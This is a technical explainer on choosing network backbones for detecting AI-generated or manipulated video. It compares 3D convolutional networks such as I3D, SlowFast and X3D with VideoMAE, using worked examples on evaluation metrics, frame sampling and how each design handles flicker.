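# Choosing a backbone for detecting fake video: 3D convolutional networks, video masked autoencoders and CLIP-based video models

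## What a backbone does and what it has to detect

A fake-video detector decides, from the video file alone, whether a camera recorded the scene or software made or altered it. Most detectors have two parts. The backbone, a large network already trained on another task, turns the clip into a list of numbers that describe it. The readout, a much smaller set of layers, turns those numbers into one score for real or fake. Developers usually choose an existing backbone, often from one of three families: 3D convolutional networks such as I3D, masked autoencoders such as VideoMAE, and video models built on the image-text model CLIP, such as X-CLIP.

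### From clip to score

To a computer, a clip is a block of numbers with four dimensions: frames, height, width and colour. Sixteen frames of 224 by 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, come to 16 × 224 × 224 × 3, or about 2.4 million numbers. Reducing a video to this size discards information before the backbone processes it. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames, so a detector that takes sixteen at even spacing gets one roughly every 0.6 seconds and may miss a flicker between neighbouring frames. Shrinking a high-definition frame to 224 pixels a side also degrades fine texture.

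The backbone condenses the block into a feature vector, typically several hundred or a few thousand numbers long. *MTOR* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a detector for wholly synthetic clips, uses a simple method to get from this vector to a score. Its video encoder outputs one vector for the clip. A captioning model writes a description of the same clip, and a text encoder turns the description into a second vector. The two vectors are joined end to end and fed into a small network, which outputs two numbers, ℓ₀ for real and ℓ₁ for fake. The score is the difference s = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀, and a positive score indicates fake. The usual conversion to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns a score of 2 into an 88% probability that the clip is fake.

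This part of MTOR uses a frozen backbone, meaning that the encoders' weights stay fixed and only the small network learns from real and fake clips. Fine-tuning instead continues training some or all of the backbone's weights on real and fake clips. Freezing takes little compute and keeps the general features intact, but no readout can recover a trace that the backbone has discarded. Fine-tuning can recover the trace, but it can also fit the backbone closely to the quirks of the fakes in the training set.

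Pretraining is the earlier round of learning, on a task with plenty of data. The classic task for video is action recognition, which means naming what the people in a clip are doing. Forensic researchers borrowed action-recognition networks because they accept a whole clip and combine information across frames, their trained weights are free to download, and a few thousand forged clips would not be enough to train one from scratch. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) still lists I3D and VideoMAE as "video classification models", alongside detectors designed to find AI-generated video.

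This borrowing has a drawback, though. "Tennis serve" is the right label whether the footage is crisp or badly compressed, so training on such labels favors features that ignore fine texture, which is one of the places where a forgery shows. *DeMamba* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes related weaknesses in detectors: image detectors cannot model inconsistencies over time, and video detectors struggle with local inconsistencies within a frame.

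### Convolution, attention and inductive bias

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so one filter produces a map of how strongly a small pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears across the input. A filter for still images might cover 3 × 3 pixels. A 3D filter also spans time, perhaps 3 × 3 pixels over three frames, so it can respond to an edge that moves or a patch that changes brightness. Each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, but stacking layers widens the range of frames that affect each output value. After n layers of three-frame filters, one output value depends on 2n + 1 frames.

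Attention connects distant parts of a clip in a single step. A transformer, a network built around attention, cuts each frame into small squares and represents each square with a feature vector called a patch token (in some designs, a token covers the same square over a few frames). From every token it computes a query q, a key k and a value v. Token i then takes in a weighted average of all the values, where the weight on token j is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), so a closer match between query and key gives a larger weight. Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The amount of computation depends on the number of query-key pairs. With squares of 16 pixels, a 224-pixel frame gives 196 tokens and sixteen frames give 3,136. Attention across all these tokens involves about 9.8 million pairs in each layer, while attention confined to single frames involves about 0.6 million. Video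 transformers differ largely in how they reduce the number of pairs.

An inductive bias is whatever a model's architecture or pretraining makes easy to learn, before the model is trained on real and fake videos. Convolution builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs, which suit detecting a faint texture that repeats across a frame. Attention builds in fewer assumptions and usually needs more data, but it can directly compare a face in the first frame with the same face in the last. Pretraining adds another bias. VideoMAE learned by filling in hidden parts of clips and CLIP by matching images to captions, so their features differ even though both use attention. These biases give reasons to expect certain strengths from a backbone, but they don't establish how well it detects fake video.

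### Kinds of fake video

Face manipulation changes a face in a real recording. The forger swaps in another person's face, makes the face copy someone else's expressions (reenactment), or alters the lip movements to match new speech. Talking heads, which software animates from a single photograph, also belong in this group.

In generated video, a model synthesises the whole clip. Text-to-video models work from a written prompt, image-to-video models animate or extend a picture, and video-to-video models rework an existing clip. These labels describe the input, so one generator can appear under several of them. AIGVDBench, a benchmark built by Ma and colleagues, has 23 text-to-video entries, six image-to-video and two video-to-video, and the LTX model appears in all three groups. The input can matter a good deal for detection. An image-to-video clip may open on a genuine photograph, so the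 early frames may carry weak traces of generation and more of the evidence may lie in the movement.

Video forensics grew out of detecting face manipulation (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026). Early methods tracked blinking, head motion, or the seam where a new face blends into the old frame. A full-scene generator also generates the setting, camera movement and action, so facial cues cover little or none of the picture. Researchers now often treat face manipulation and full-scene generation as separate problems. Ma and colleagues exclude face deepfakes from their benchmark, so a good result on it is weak evidence that a detector can identify face swaps.

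The generators change fast. Prominent ones in late 2026 include ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, Kuaishou's Kling 4.0, Alibaba's Wan 3.0, Google's Gemini Omni and Veo, SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine and MiniMax H3. How widely people use each one is harder to establish. Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and the weekly ranking in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) both use blind votes to measure which output people prefer, not which generator they use. A DoNews column, *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*, reports that Seedance has reached nearly 95% of the short-drama industry. OpenAI's Sora, which is common in older benchmarks, had been closed for about half a year by early November 2026, though DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) predicts that it will restart.

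Published tests use much older generators than those on this list. The newest generators in AIGVDBench date from March 2025, and Ma and colleagues left out Veo 3 and Sora 2 because of regional access limits and the workload. Clips have also grown longer. Most fakes in Chen and colleagues' GenVideo dataset last two to six seconds, whereas Nangia (2026) announced 15-second clips in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, and DoNews puts Kling 4.0's limit at 30 seconds. Sixteen evenly spaced frames from a 30-second clip are almost two seconds apart.

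### Traces within a frame and between frames

Many generators first produce a small, compressed version of the picture and then enlarge it. The enlarging layers, called upsampling layers, repeat the same arithmetic at regular intervals and can leave a faint periodic pattern across the frame. Viewers rarely notice this pattern, but a Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine waves, can reveal it as extra energy at particular frequencies. Early detectors of synthetic images relied on such patterns. Jia and colleagues point out that the patterns often reflected one particular implementation, so a detector could be better at recognising that implementation than at recognising synthetic images in general.

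Other faults within a frame are visible to anyone who looks closely, such as a hand with an extra finger or lettering that turns into squiggles. For *Verus-Insight*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had people go through generated clips frame by frame and record each visible fault, with its time span and a box around the affected area. Their test set favours small, brief faults, which a detector can easily miss if it samples few frames.

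The obvious traces between frames are flicker, where brightness or texture jumps from one frame to the next, and drift, where a face or an object slowly turns into a slightly different one. Each frame may look fine by itself, so frame-by-frame detectors can miss these faults, as *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) notes. But real footage also has cuts, motion blur and compression noise, and *SCRiD* (2026) says it is still difficult to tell synthesis artifacts from natural variation.

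Another trace is too little variation over time, which Wang and colleagues found in generated clips and call temporal over-regularity. In one measurement, they averaged each frame's patch tokens into a single vector and took the cosine similarity between the vectors of consecutive frames, which approaches 1 as the vectors line up. Generated clips had a higher average similarity and a smaller spread than real clips. A detector that has learned to equate instability with forgery could therefore mistake an overly smooth fake for a real video.

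It is less clear how much of that gap comes from synthesis. Most of the generated test clips in GenVideo last one to four seconds, while most of the real ones last ten to thirty. If a detector takes the same number of evenly spaced frames from each clip, the real frames will be further apart in time and will look less alike for that reason alone. Sampling frames at a fixed interval would remove this particular problem.

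### Reading the scores

Suppose a detector gives three fakes the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real clips 0.5 and 0.1. To classify the clips, someone has to pick a threshold and call everything above it fake. With a threshold of 0.7, only the 0.9 clip is called fake. Average precision and AUC need no threshold because they depend only on the order of the scores.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value here |
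|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.7 | Share of all clips with the right verdict | 3/5 |
| Recall at 0.7 | Share of the fakes that the detector flags | 1/3 |
| Precision at 0.7 | Share of flagged clips that are fake | 1 |
| F1 at 0.7 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 1/2 |
| Balanced accuracy at 0.7 | Mean of the recall on fakes and the recall on real clips | 2/3 |
| Average precision (AP) | Going down the ranking, the mean of the precision at each fake: (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3 | 11/12 |
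| AUC | Share of fake-real pairs in which the fake scores higher | 5/6 |

AUC is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real clip. For example, three fakes and two real clips make six pairs. If the only pair ranked wrongly is a fake that scores 0.4 and a real clip that scores 0.5, the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. An AUC of 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. Below 50%, the detector tends to score real clips higher than fakes.

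The same five scores give an AUC of 83% but an accuracy of only 60%. The ranking is decent but the threshold is bad; a threshold of 0.55 would give an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of clips. A detector that called everything fake would also be 60% accurate on this test, although its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. AP depends on the mix too. If the test contained two copies of each real clip, AUC would stay at 83% while AP would fall from about 92% to 87%. Two papers that report different measures may therefore reach different conclusions about the same detector without either being wrong.

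A detector can give the correct verdict without finding the fault a person would point to. In the development tests for *Verus-Insight*, one version had a balanced accuracy of 86% on the verdict but an F1 of about 19% for recovering the faults that annotators had marked.

The most useful measure of practical performance is usually a cross-generator test, which uses clips from generators absent from the training data. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on fakes from a single generator, Open-Sora, and tested them on twenty sets of clips from open-source generators. MViTv2, a video transformer, reached an AUC of 100% on Open-Sora but 48.7% on Wan 2.1, slightly below chance. The generators in a cross-generator test can still be closely related to those in the training data. For example, Chen and colleagues train on one version of VideoCrafter and include an earlier version in the test set.

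Detectors can also succeed through a shortcut, a feature that separates real from fake in one dataset but has nothing to do with forgery. If all the fakes came in one video format and all the real clips in another, a detector could score perfectly by recognising the format. Subject matter can also be a shortcut. When Wang and colleagues gave a classifier only the machine-written captions, it reached an AUC of 92.8% on GenVideo. They take this as a sign that meaning is a useful cue. The score could also arise because the fakes and the real clips in GenVideo show different sorts of scene, in which case the cue would vanish once both showed the same things. AIGVDBench partly guards against both problems, because Ma and colleagues re-encoded every clip with the H.264 codec and used shared prompts to match the clips from open-source generators with real ones.

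## 3D convolutional networks

Researchers developed the main 3D convolutional networks for action recognition between 2014 and 2020. The designs differ mostly in how much computation they use to process changes over time and in the spacing between the frames they compare. Both choices affect which traces of forgery a detector can find.

### How a 3D filter works

Take one colour channel x of a clip and a filter W (also called a kernel) that covers three frames and 3 × 3 pixels. As W slides across the frame and forward in time, its output at frame t, row r and column c is

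y(t, r, c) = b + Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ W(i, j, k) · x(t + i, r + j, c + k)

where i, j and k each run over −1, 0 and 1, and b is a learned constant. The filter has 27 weights and uses the same ones at every position in the clip. In deeper layers the input consists of many channels, which are the output maps of the layer before, so each filter has 27 weights per channel and adds up the results. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels therefore has 27 × 64 × 64 = 110,592 weights, three times as many as a 2D layer with 3 × 3 filters.

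*A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compared 18-layer networks with and without 3D filters on Kinetics, a collection of short YouTube clips showing 400 human actions. With 16-frame clips, a network with 3D filters classified 64.2% of the actions correctly, against 60.5% for one that processed each frame separately and pooled the results at the end. The gap is modest, and the 3D network also had about three times as many weights. Many actions are recognisable from a single frame, so training a network to recognise actions only weakly encourages it to learn about time.

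*Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (2014) introduced C3D, an early 3D network. It used 3 × 3 × 3 filters throughout, which worked better than varying their length in time from layer to layer, according to the survey *Enhancing Video Understanding* (2025). But C3D could not start from the weights of an image classifier, and a close copy of it with 79 million parameters reached only 56.1% on Kinetics.

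### I3D and filter inflation

Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, who trained that copy, found a way to reuse image networks. They began with Inception-v1, a classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and "inflated" its N × N filters to N × N × N. To set the new weights, they copied each 2D filter N times along the time axis and divided by N:

W₃D(i, j, k) = W₂D(j, k) / N

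When a video is a single photograph repeated, each of the N slices of the filter contributes 1/N of the original response, and the slices add up to exactly that response. The features are then constant over time, so the later pooling and nonlinear steps also give the same results as in the image network. I3D is therefore a working image classifier before any training on video. Starting this way raised its accuracy on Kinetics from 68.4% to 71.1%.

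I3D trains on 64 consecutive frames at 25 frames per second, or 2.56 seconds of video. It has about 12 million parameters and needs about 108 GFLOPs (billions of multiply-add operations) per clip. Carreira and Zisserman also trained a second copy on optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames. Averaging the two networks' predictions raised accuracy to 74.2% but doubled the parameters and the computation, not including the computation needed to estimate the flow.

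The name I3D now covers several networks, so a benchmark entry labelled "I3D" is hard to interpret without knowing the underlying image classifier, the number of parameters and how frames are sampled. For example, *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) uses for comparison a version built on the image classifier ResNet-50. It has 28 million parameters and takes eight frames, spaced eight apart.

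### What inflation does to a flicker

Suppose the brightness of a patch alternates around its normal level: +3, −3, +3. For simplicity, consider only the weights along time. A newly inflated three-frame filter has weights of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so it takes an average:

(3 − 3 + 3) / 3 = 1

A filter with weights 1, −2 and 1 computes a second difference, which measures how sharply the brightness changes course:

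1 × 3 + (−2) × (−3) + 1 × 3 = 12

The difference between the two filters is clearer once the patch's normal brightness is included. If that level is 100, the patch's values are 103, 97 and 103. The averaging filter outputs 101, almost the same as the 100 it would output without flicker. The second difference is still 12, whereas it is 0 for a patch that is steady or brightens at a constant rate. A camera flash or a cut also gives a large value, so a strong response does not prove forgery. I3D's first layer spans seven frames, and at the start of training it would reduce the flicker's effect on the average further, to 3/7. *D3* (2025), a detector that needs no training, relies on second-order features, which are closely related to the second difference.

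I3D can therefore represent a flicker detector, but its filters start as averages, and training has to change them. Mansimov, Srivastava and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Initialization Strategies of Spatio-Temporal Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this may not happen when data are scarce. They converted the first two layers of an image network to 3D and trained it on about 9,500 action videos. Starting from an average gave 72.0% accuracy, barely above the original 2D network's 71.8%, and the slices of each filter still looked much alike after training. Starting with a positive weight on one frame and negative weights on the others gave 73.9%. For three frames, those weights are 5/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which give a response of 5 to the flicker above. The differences are small and come from one split of one dataset, but they fit the idea that training struggles to move filters away from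 an average.

Most developers download I3D after its training on Kinetics, so the state of those trained filters matters more. Carreira and Zisserman's pictures of the first layer show rich structure over time, with filters that no longer resemble the image filters they came from. *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2017) reports a less encouraging result. In the lower layers it examined, the weights on neighbouring frames clustered close to zero, so the filters used mainly the centre frame. The two findings may differ because they concern different layers, since Xie and colleagues plotted filters three frames long and the first layer's filters are seven frames long. A filter with weights 0, 1 and 0 would at least pass the flicker on, as −3, and a later layer could compare it with the values from neighbouring frames.

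Xie and colleagues also played test clips backwards. I3D scored 71.1% on Kinetics in either direction. On Something-Something, a dataset with classes such as pushing an object from left to right, its accuracy fell from 45.8% to 15.2%. The network learned the direction of time when the labels depended on it. But this test does not show whether I3D responds to flicker, because the weights 1, −2, 1 are the same in both directions.

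*A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022) compared how many of a network's units encode static appearance and how many encode change over time. In I3D and X3D, far more units encoded appearance than change, and I3D had about as many units for change as a 2D network did. *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) found the same bias towards appearance in most of the video models it examined, although single channels could encode both kinds of information.

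These results all concern actions, and training on forgeries can change the filters. Even so, *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification* (2026) raised I3D's score on GenVidBench, a benchmark of generated video, from 49.2 to 91.9 by adding a noise-amplification method, which suggests that I3D can use faint traces but does not reliably find them without help. Two face-forgery detectors, FTCN and AltFreezing, instead change the filters or the training schedule to make the network learn from changes over time.

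### Factorised filters

A full 3 × 3 × 3 filter learns appearance and change over time together, while a factorised one uses a 1 × 3 × 3 filter to process each frame and then a 3 × 1 × 1 filter to combine the results over time. With 64 channels throughout, the two steps need 36,864 + 12,288 = 49,152 weights, less than half of the 110,592 in the full filter.

S3D, by Xie and colleagues, applies this split to I3D. It cuts the parameters from 12.06 million to 8.77 million and the computation from 107.9 to 66.4 GFLOPs, and raises accuracy on Kinetics from 71.1% to 72.2%. Xie and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting.

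Tran and colleagues put the savings back into the network. Their design, R(2+1)D, widens the middle of each pair until it has as many weights as the full 3D layer. For a layer with Nᵢₙ input and Nₒᵤₜ output channels, filters t frames long and d pixels wide, the number of channels in the middle is

M = ⌊ t d² Nᵢₙ Nₒᵤₜ / (d² Nᵢₙ + t Nₒᵤₜ) ⌋

R(2+1)D replaces each 3D convolution with a 2D spatial convolution followed by a 1D temporal one, and chooses the number of channels between them, M, to keep the number of weights about the same. For a 3 × 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels, M is 144, and both versions have exactly 110,592 weights. The 18-layer R(2+1)D reached 68.0% accuracy on Kinetics, against 64.2% for a network of the same size with full 3D convolutions. Its error was also lower on the training clips, so the split seems to make the network easier to train. The split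 also adds a nonlinear step between the two convolutions.

Factorising 3D convolutions into spatial and temporal filters should make flicker only slightly harder to detect. A patch that flickers in place is a fixed spatial pattern multiplied by a pattern over time, so it can be matched by one spatial filter that responds to the patch and one temporal filter that takes the second difference. An edge that moves sideways can't be separated this way, so the network needs several spatial filters to represent it.

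Xie and colleagues also reduced computation in a way that looks riskier for forensics. They kept 3D filters in the upper layers and used 2D filters below, which usually gave better accuracy for the same computation. Such a network compares frames only after pooling has merged much of the fine detail. This tradeoff suits action recognition, but a pixel-level flicker may be gone by then.

### SlowFast

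Objects in a scene usually keep their identity while they move, so a network can update its estimate of what they are less often than its estimate of how they move. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a network with two paths. In the basic version, both paths cover the same 64 frames. The Slow path takes every sixteenth frame (4 in total), and the Fast path takes every second frame (32 in total). The Fast path has an eighth as many channels as the Slow path. It keeps all 32 time steps until the final pooling and passes features to the Slow path at several stages.

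The Fast path has only 0.53 million parameters, against 32.4 million for the Slow path. On Kinetics, the Fast path alone reaches 51.7%, the Slow path alone 72.6%, and the two together 75.6%. Feeding the Fast path grey frames instead of colour barely changes the combined result (75.5%), so it contributes mainly motion information to action recognition. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* likewise found that the Fast path carried more information about change when trained together with the Slow path.

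The drawback of this division for detection is that neither path is well suited to capturing subtle texture that changes rapidly. The Fast path takes closely spaced frames but has only eight filters in its first layer, which limits how much fine texture it can represent. The Slow path has 64, but its four frames are more than half a second apart at 25 frames per second, and its early layers do not compare frames.

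### X3D

In *X3D*, Feichtenhofer (2020) enlarged a very small image network step by step, starting from one that took a single frame of 112 × 112 pixels. Each step roughly doubled the computation in one of six ways: a higher frame rate, a longer clip at a higher frame rate, larger frames, more layers, more channels throughout the network, or more channels only in the middle of each block. Feichtenhofer trained a candidate for each option and kept the best. The selected steps repeatedly added frames or enlarged them, and did not increase the overall number of channels until late in the search.

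X3D's 3D filters also work on one channel at a time, and separate 1 × 1 × 1 filters mix the channels. *Video Classification with Channel-Separated Convolutional Networks* (2019) describes this arrangement. With 64 channels, it takes 27 × 64 + 64 × 64 = 5,824 weights instead of 110,592. The medium model, X3D-M, has 3.8 million parameters and reaches 76.0% on Kinetics. It keeps all its time steps until the final pooling, and the XL version takes frames of 312 pixels, which preserve more texture than the usual 224. However, the search optimised accuracy on action recognition, so the resulting balance between frames, resolution and channels may not suit forgery detection.

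### Input length, frame gaps and reach

The following figures come from Feichtenhofer, Xie and colleagues, and the papers that introduced each network. Computation is for one clip at the frame size shown, and the time covered assumes 25 frames per second.

| Network | Parameters | GFLOPs | Frame size | Frames | Gap between frames | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D (colour only) | 12M | 108 | 224 | 64 | 1 | 2.6 s |
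| S3D | 8.8M | 66 | 224 | 64 | 1 | 2.6 s |
| R(2+1)D, 34 layers | 63.6M | 152 | 112 | 32 | 1 | 1.3 s |
| SlowFast, basic version | 34.4M | 36 | 256 | 4 and 32 | 16 and 2 | 2.6 s |
| X3D-M | 3.8M | 6.2 | 256 | 16 | 5 | 3.2 s |

The gap between sampled frames can determine whether a flicker reaches the network. If brightness alternates on every frame, every second frame has the same brightness, so sampling only those frames removes the flicker. Both paths of SlowFast use even gaps and would miss this flicker however well they were trained. X3D-M's gap of five is odd, so the alternation survives, though the objects in the frame may have moved between samples. I3D and R(2+1)D take every frame, so they also keep the alternation. Slower flickers are less sensitive to the exact gap. A developer can change the sampling, but the pretrained filters then receive motion at a speed they were not trained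 on.

On paper, all of these networks can combine information from the whole clip. In I3D, one value after the early layers depends on 7 frames and 11 × 11 pixels, and one value near the end on up to 99 frames and 539 × 539 pixels, more than the clip contains. The practical reach is shorter. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the influence of the input on an output value falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. For n layers of filters with equal weights and width N, the standard deviation of that curve is

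√(n (N² − 1) / 12)

With 24 layers of three-frame filters, an output value can depend on 49 frames. If each filter weights its three frames equally, as in a newly inflated network, the influence is spread around the middle frame with a standard deviation of only 4 frames, so about 95% of it comes from the middle 17. Skipping positions between layers widens this effective reach, and Luo and colleagues found that training can widen it too. Shortcut connections between layers, which ResNets use heavily, narrow it.

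### Predictions for detection

Convolution has an inductive bias towards local patterns that can occur anywhere in the input. Bertasius and colleagues expect this bias to help when the training set is small but to make distant relationships harder to model. The bias leads to several predictions about fake video, which later sections compare with detection results.

3D convolutional networks should do well on short, local flicker and on texture that repeats across the frame. There is less reason to expect this for a trace confined to a tiny area. With 224-pixel frames, X3D-M reduces each frame layer by layer to a 7 × 7 grid, then averages over 16 × 7 × 7 = 784 positions. A response of 12 at one position adds only about 0.015 to the average, so it may barely affect the output.

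3D convolutional networks should need fewer training clips than transformers, at least for learning patterns over time. Bertasius and colleagues compared two of these networks, I3D and SlowFast, with their video transformer, TimeSformer, on fractions of two datasets. On Something-Something, TimeSformer beat both only when trained on at least 75% of the training clips. On Kinetics, it beat them at every training set size, so the advantage of convolution does not hold even across all action datasets.

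It is reasonable to expect X3D to need little compute, but doubtful that 3D convolutional networks in general do. Convolution has an advantage on long clips, because doubling the number of frames doubles its compute but quadruples that of attention between all pairs of patch tokens. But TimeSformer avoids comparing all pairs, and in Bertasius and colleagues' tests it needed 0.59 trillion operations per video, compared with 1.11 trillion for I3D and 1.97 trillion for SlowFast. X3D-M needs about 0.19 trillion, even when it averages its predictions over 30 views of each video.

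3D convolutional networks are expected to struggle with inconsistencies between distant regions or moments. For example, a reflection may not match the person in front of the mirror, or a face may change so slowly that every half-second looks normal. A convolutional network has to pass the relevant details through many layers before it can compare them, and pooling discards some of them. *Non-local Neural Networks* (2017) added blocks that compare distant positions directly, which improved action recognition, so a hybrid may avoid this weakness of plain convolution. A face that drifts over ten seconds is a further problem for all the networks in the table, because no single clip contains both the beginning and end of the change. Averaging the scores of several clips would not help, since each clip could look genuine on its own.

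## Video masked autoencoders

A transformer can compare distant parts of a clip within a single layer, which is where 3D convolutional networks are weakest, but it normally needs a lot of labelled video to learn to do so. In *VideoMAE*, Tong, Song and colleagues (2022) removed much of that need by hiding most of each clip and pretraining a network to fill in the missing pixels, which requires no labels. A standard video transformer trained from scratch on Something-Something V2 reached 32.6% accuracy, and pretraining it first on the same clips raised this to 69.6%. On HMDB51, which has only about 3,500 training clips, pretraining raised accuracy from 18.0% to 62.6%.

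### From clip to missing pixels

VideoMAE takes 16 frames of 224 × 224 pixels. On Kinetics it uses every fourth frame, so a clip covers about 2.6 seconds at 25 frames per second. It cuts the clip into blocks of 2 frames by 16 × 16 pixels, which gives

(16/2) × (224/16) × (224/16) = 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 blocks.

Each block contains 2 × 16 × 16 × 3 = 1,536 colour values. In the base model, a linear layer converts them into a patch token of 768 numbers, to which the model adds a code for the block's position.

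VideoMAE then picks about 90% of the 196 squares in the frame at random and hides those squares at all eight time steps. The hidden regions form tubes that run through the whole clip. Twenty squares stay visible, or 20 × 8 = 160 tokens. The encoder, a transformer with 12 layers, processes only these. A lighter decoder, with four layers of half the width, receives the encoder's output plus a placeholder for each hidden block and predicts that block's 1,536 values. The loss is the mean squared error over the hidden blocks:

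L = (1/|Ω|) Σ ‖I(p) − Î(p)‖², summed over every block p in Ω

Here Ω is the set of hidden blocks, I(p) contains the true values of block p, and Î(p) contains the predicted values. VideoMAE first normalises the true values within each block, so the decoder predicts the block's pattern but not its overall brightness or contrast. After pretraining, developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder as the backbone.

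### Why the mask forms tubes

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a network could fill many gaps by copying. Hiding whole frames makes this easy, because the same wall or face is visible a moment earlier or later. Hiding blocks at random also leaves plenty to copy. If 90% of blocks are hidden independently, the chance that a hidden block's square is visible in at least one of the other seven time steps is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Tubes hide the same squares at every time step, so that chance is zero and the network has to infer anything that stays still behind the mask from its surroundings. A moving object may still pass from a hidden square into a visible one, so following motion can help the network fill the gaps.

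Tong and colleagues compared these ways of masking on Something-Something V2. Accuracy was 61.5% with 14 of the 16 frames hidden, 68.3% with random blocks hidden and 69.6% with tubes hidden. Most of the improvement therefore came from spreading the mask across the picture. Increasing the share of hidden squares from 75% to 90% also raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

Such heavy masking may cause the model to miss small details. In one example, VideoMAE missed the motion of a very small object, and Tong and colleagues suspect that the mask had hidden all the tokens containing such motion. Any movement confined to one square disappears from about nine out of ten training clips. This is a concern for forensics because the fault in a fake video may be as small as one flickering finger.

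### Attention with and without the mask

VideoMAE uses joint space-time attention, which compares every patch token with every other across all frames. All 1,568 tokens would form 1,568² ≈ 2.46 million query-key pairs per layer, but the encoder processes only the 160 visible tokens, which form 25,600 pairs, or about 1% as many. The total saving is smaller because the rest of each encoder layer still needs about 10% of its usual computation and the decoder processes all 1,568 tokens. Even so, VideoMAE completed 800 passes over Something-Something V2 in 19.5 hours on 64 GPUs, while MoCo v3, which learns by comparing altered copies of the same clip, took 61.7 hours for 300 passes.

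Nothing is masked at detection time, so this saving disappears. The encoder processes all 1,568 tokens, which takes 180 GFLOPs per clip for the base model, compared with 108 for I3D and 6.2 for X3D-M. But even the first layer can compare any two regions or moments in the clip. A change that takes ten seconds still doesn't fit into one clip with the Kinetics sampling, so slow drift is as much of a problem for VideoMAE as for I3D.

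### Detail in the last layer

I3D and X3D shrink the frame to a 7 × 7 grid by their final layers. VideoMAE keeps a 14 × 14 grid from the first layer to the last, so a small fault still has its own token when the features reach the readout.

Cui, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Readout*, tested whether those tokens contain anything useful. They ran about 63,000 test clips from AIGVDBench through VideoMAE and measured how much the token for each square changed from one time step to the next. The changes were about 20% smaller in generated clips than in real ones, a gap of 0.69 standard deviations. That would correspond to an AUC of roughly 69% for this measurement alone if both groups were normally distributed. The same measurement showed almost no gap in I3D's final feature map. A second measurement, of how uniformly the squares changed, separated real from generated clips in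 both networks, by 0.64 standard deviations in VideoMAE and 0.42 in I3D. The two backbones differ in pretraining as well as architecture, so either could explain the contrast. Averaging VideoMAE's tokens across the frame reduces the first gap from 0.69 to 0.41 standard deviations, so a readout that does this can lose some of the detail.

A full grid of tokens can still lose detail, since each token can become more abstract from layer to layer. *MARS* (2026) describes a detector built on a different transformer, PE, and compares features from several depths. Features from block 12 worked best for generated video. Those from blocks 18 and 24 lowered the score on generated video by up to 8%, but improved results on manipulated faces by about 1%. VideoMAE's last layer might keep more detail than PE's because a decoder had to rebuild pixels from it, but *MARS* does not test this.

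### Does reconstruction suit forensics?

The argument for training a network to reconstruct pixels is that it must represent edges, textures and small movements, which a network trained to name actions can ignore. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) criticizes pixel prediction for using a great deal of capacity on low-level detail, but that detail could help a network detect fakes.

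The argument against video masked autoencoders is that their loss rewards only detail the network can predict. Suppose sensor noise makes a hidden pixel one unit brighter or one unit darker than expected, with equal probability. Guessing "brighter" gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average. Guessing no noise always gives 1, so the best prediction is a smooth one. *MPF-Net* (2026), which looks for tiny fluctuations between frames, describes real camera noise as uncorrelated over time and contrasts it with the smoother changes in generated video. Noise of that kind in a visible block doesn't help predict the noise in a hidden one, so representing it doesn't reduce the loss, even though the absence of natural noise may be what distinguishes a fake.

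This argument applies less to periodic traces. A generator's upsampling layers leave a pattern that repeats across the frame, so visible blocks help predict it in hidden ones. However, VideoMAE is pretrained on ordinary videos, which probably contain few such patterns apart from those left by compression. The loss also doesn't force the encoder to discard random noise, so some may pass through and go unused until fine-tuning.

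Some detectors use the reconstruction error itself. *Mining Forgery Traces from Reconstruction Error* (2026) reports that forged segments produce larger errors because a masked autoencoder has difficulty reconstructing a forged patch from the authentic material around it. *AvatarShield* (2025) reports the opposite pattern, with more noticeable errors on real videos, using a VQ-VAE, a network that compresses a video into a limited set of codes and rebuilds it. Both results can be right, since a forged insert may clash with its real surroundings, while a wholly generated clip is internally consistent and easy to compress. If so, a large error could indicate either a forged segment or a real video. Neither result is strong evidence about VideoMAE as a backbone, because the usual detector has no decoder and never computes the error.

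### What pairing frames does to a flicker

VideoMAE merges frames in pairs before its first attention layer. If a patch's brightness alternates between 103 and 97 in successive input frames, every pair contains the same two values. A linear layer that averages them outputs 100 each time, which removes the flicker. A layer that subtracts them outputs 6 each time, which preserves the flicker inside each token but still makes successive tokens identical. A readout that measures changes from token to token would not detect the flicker in either case.

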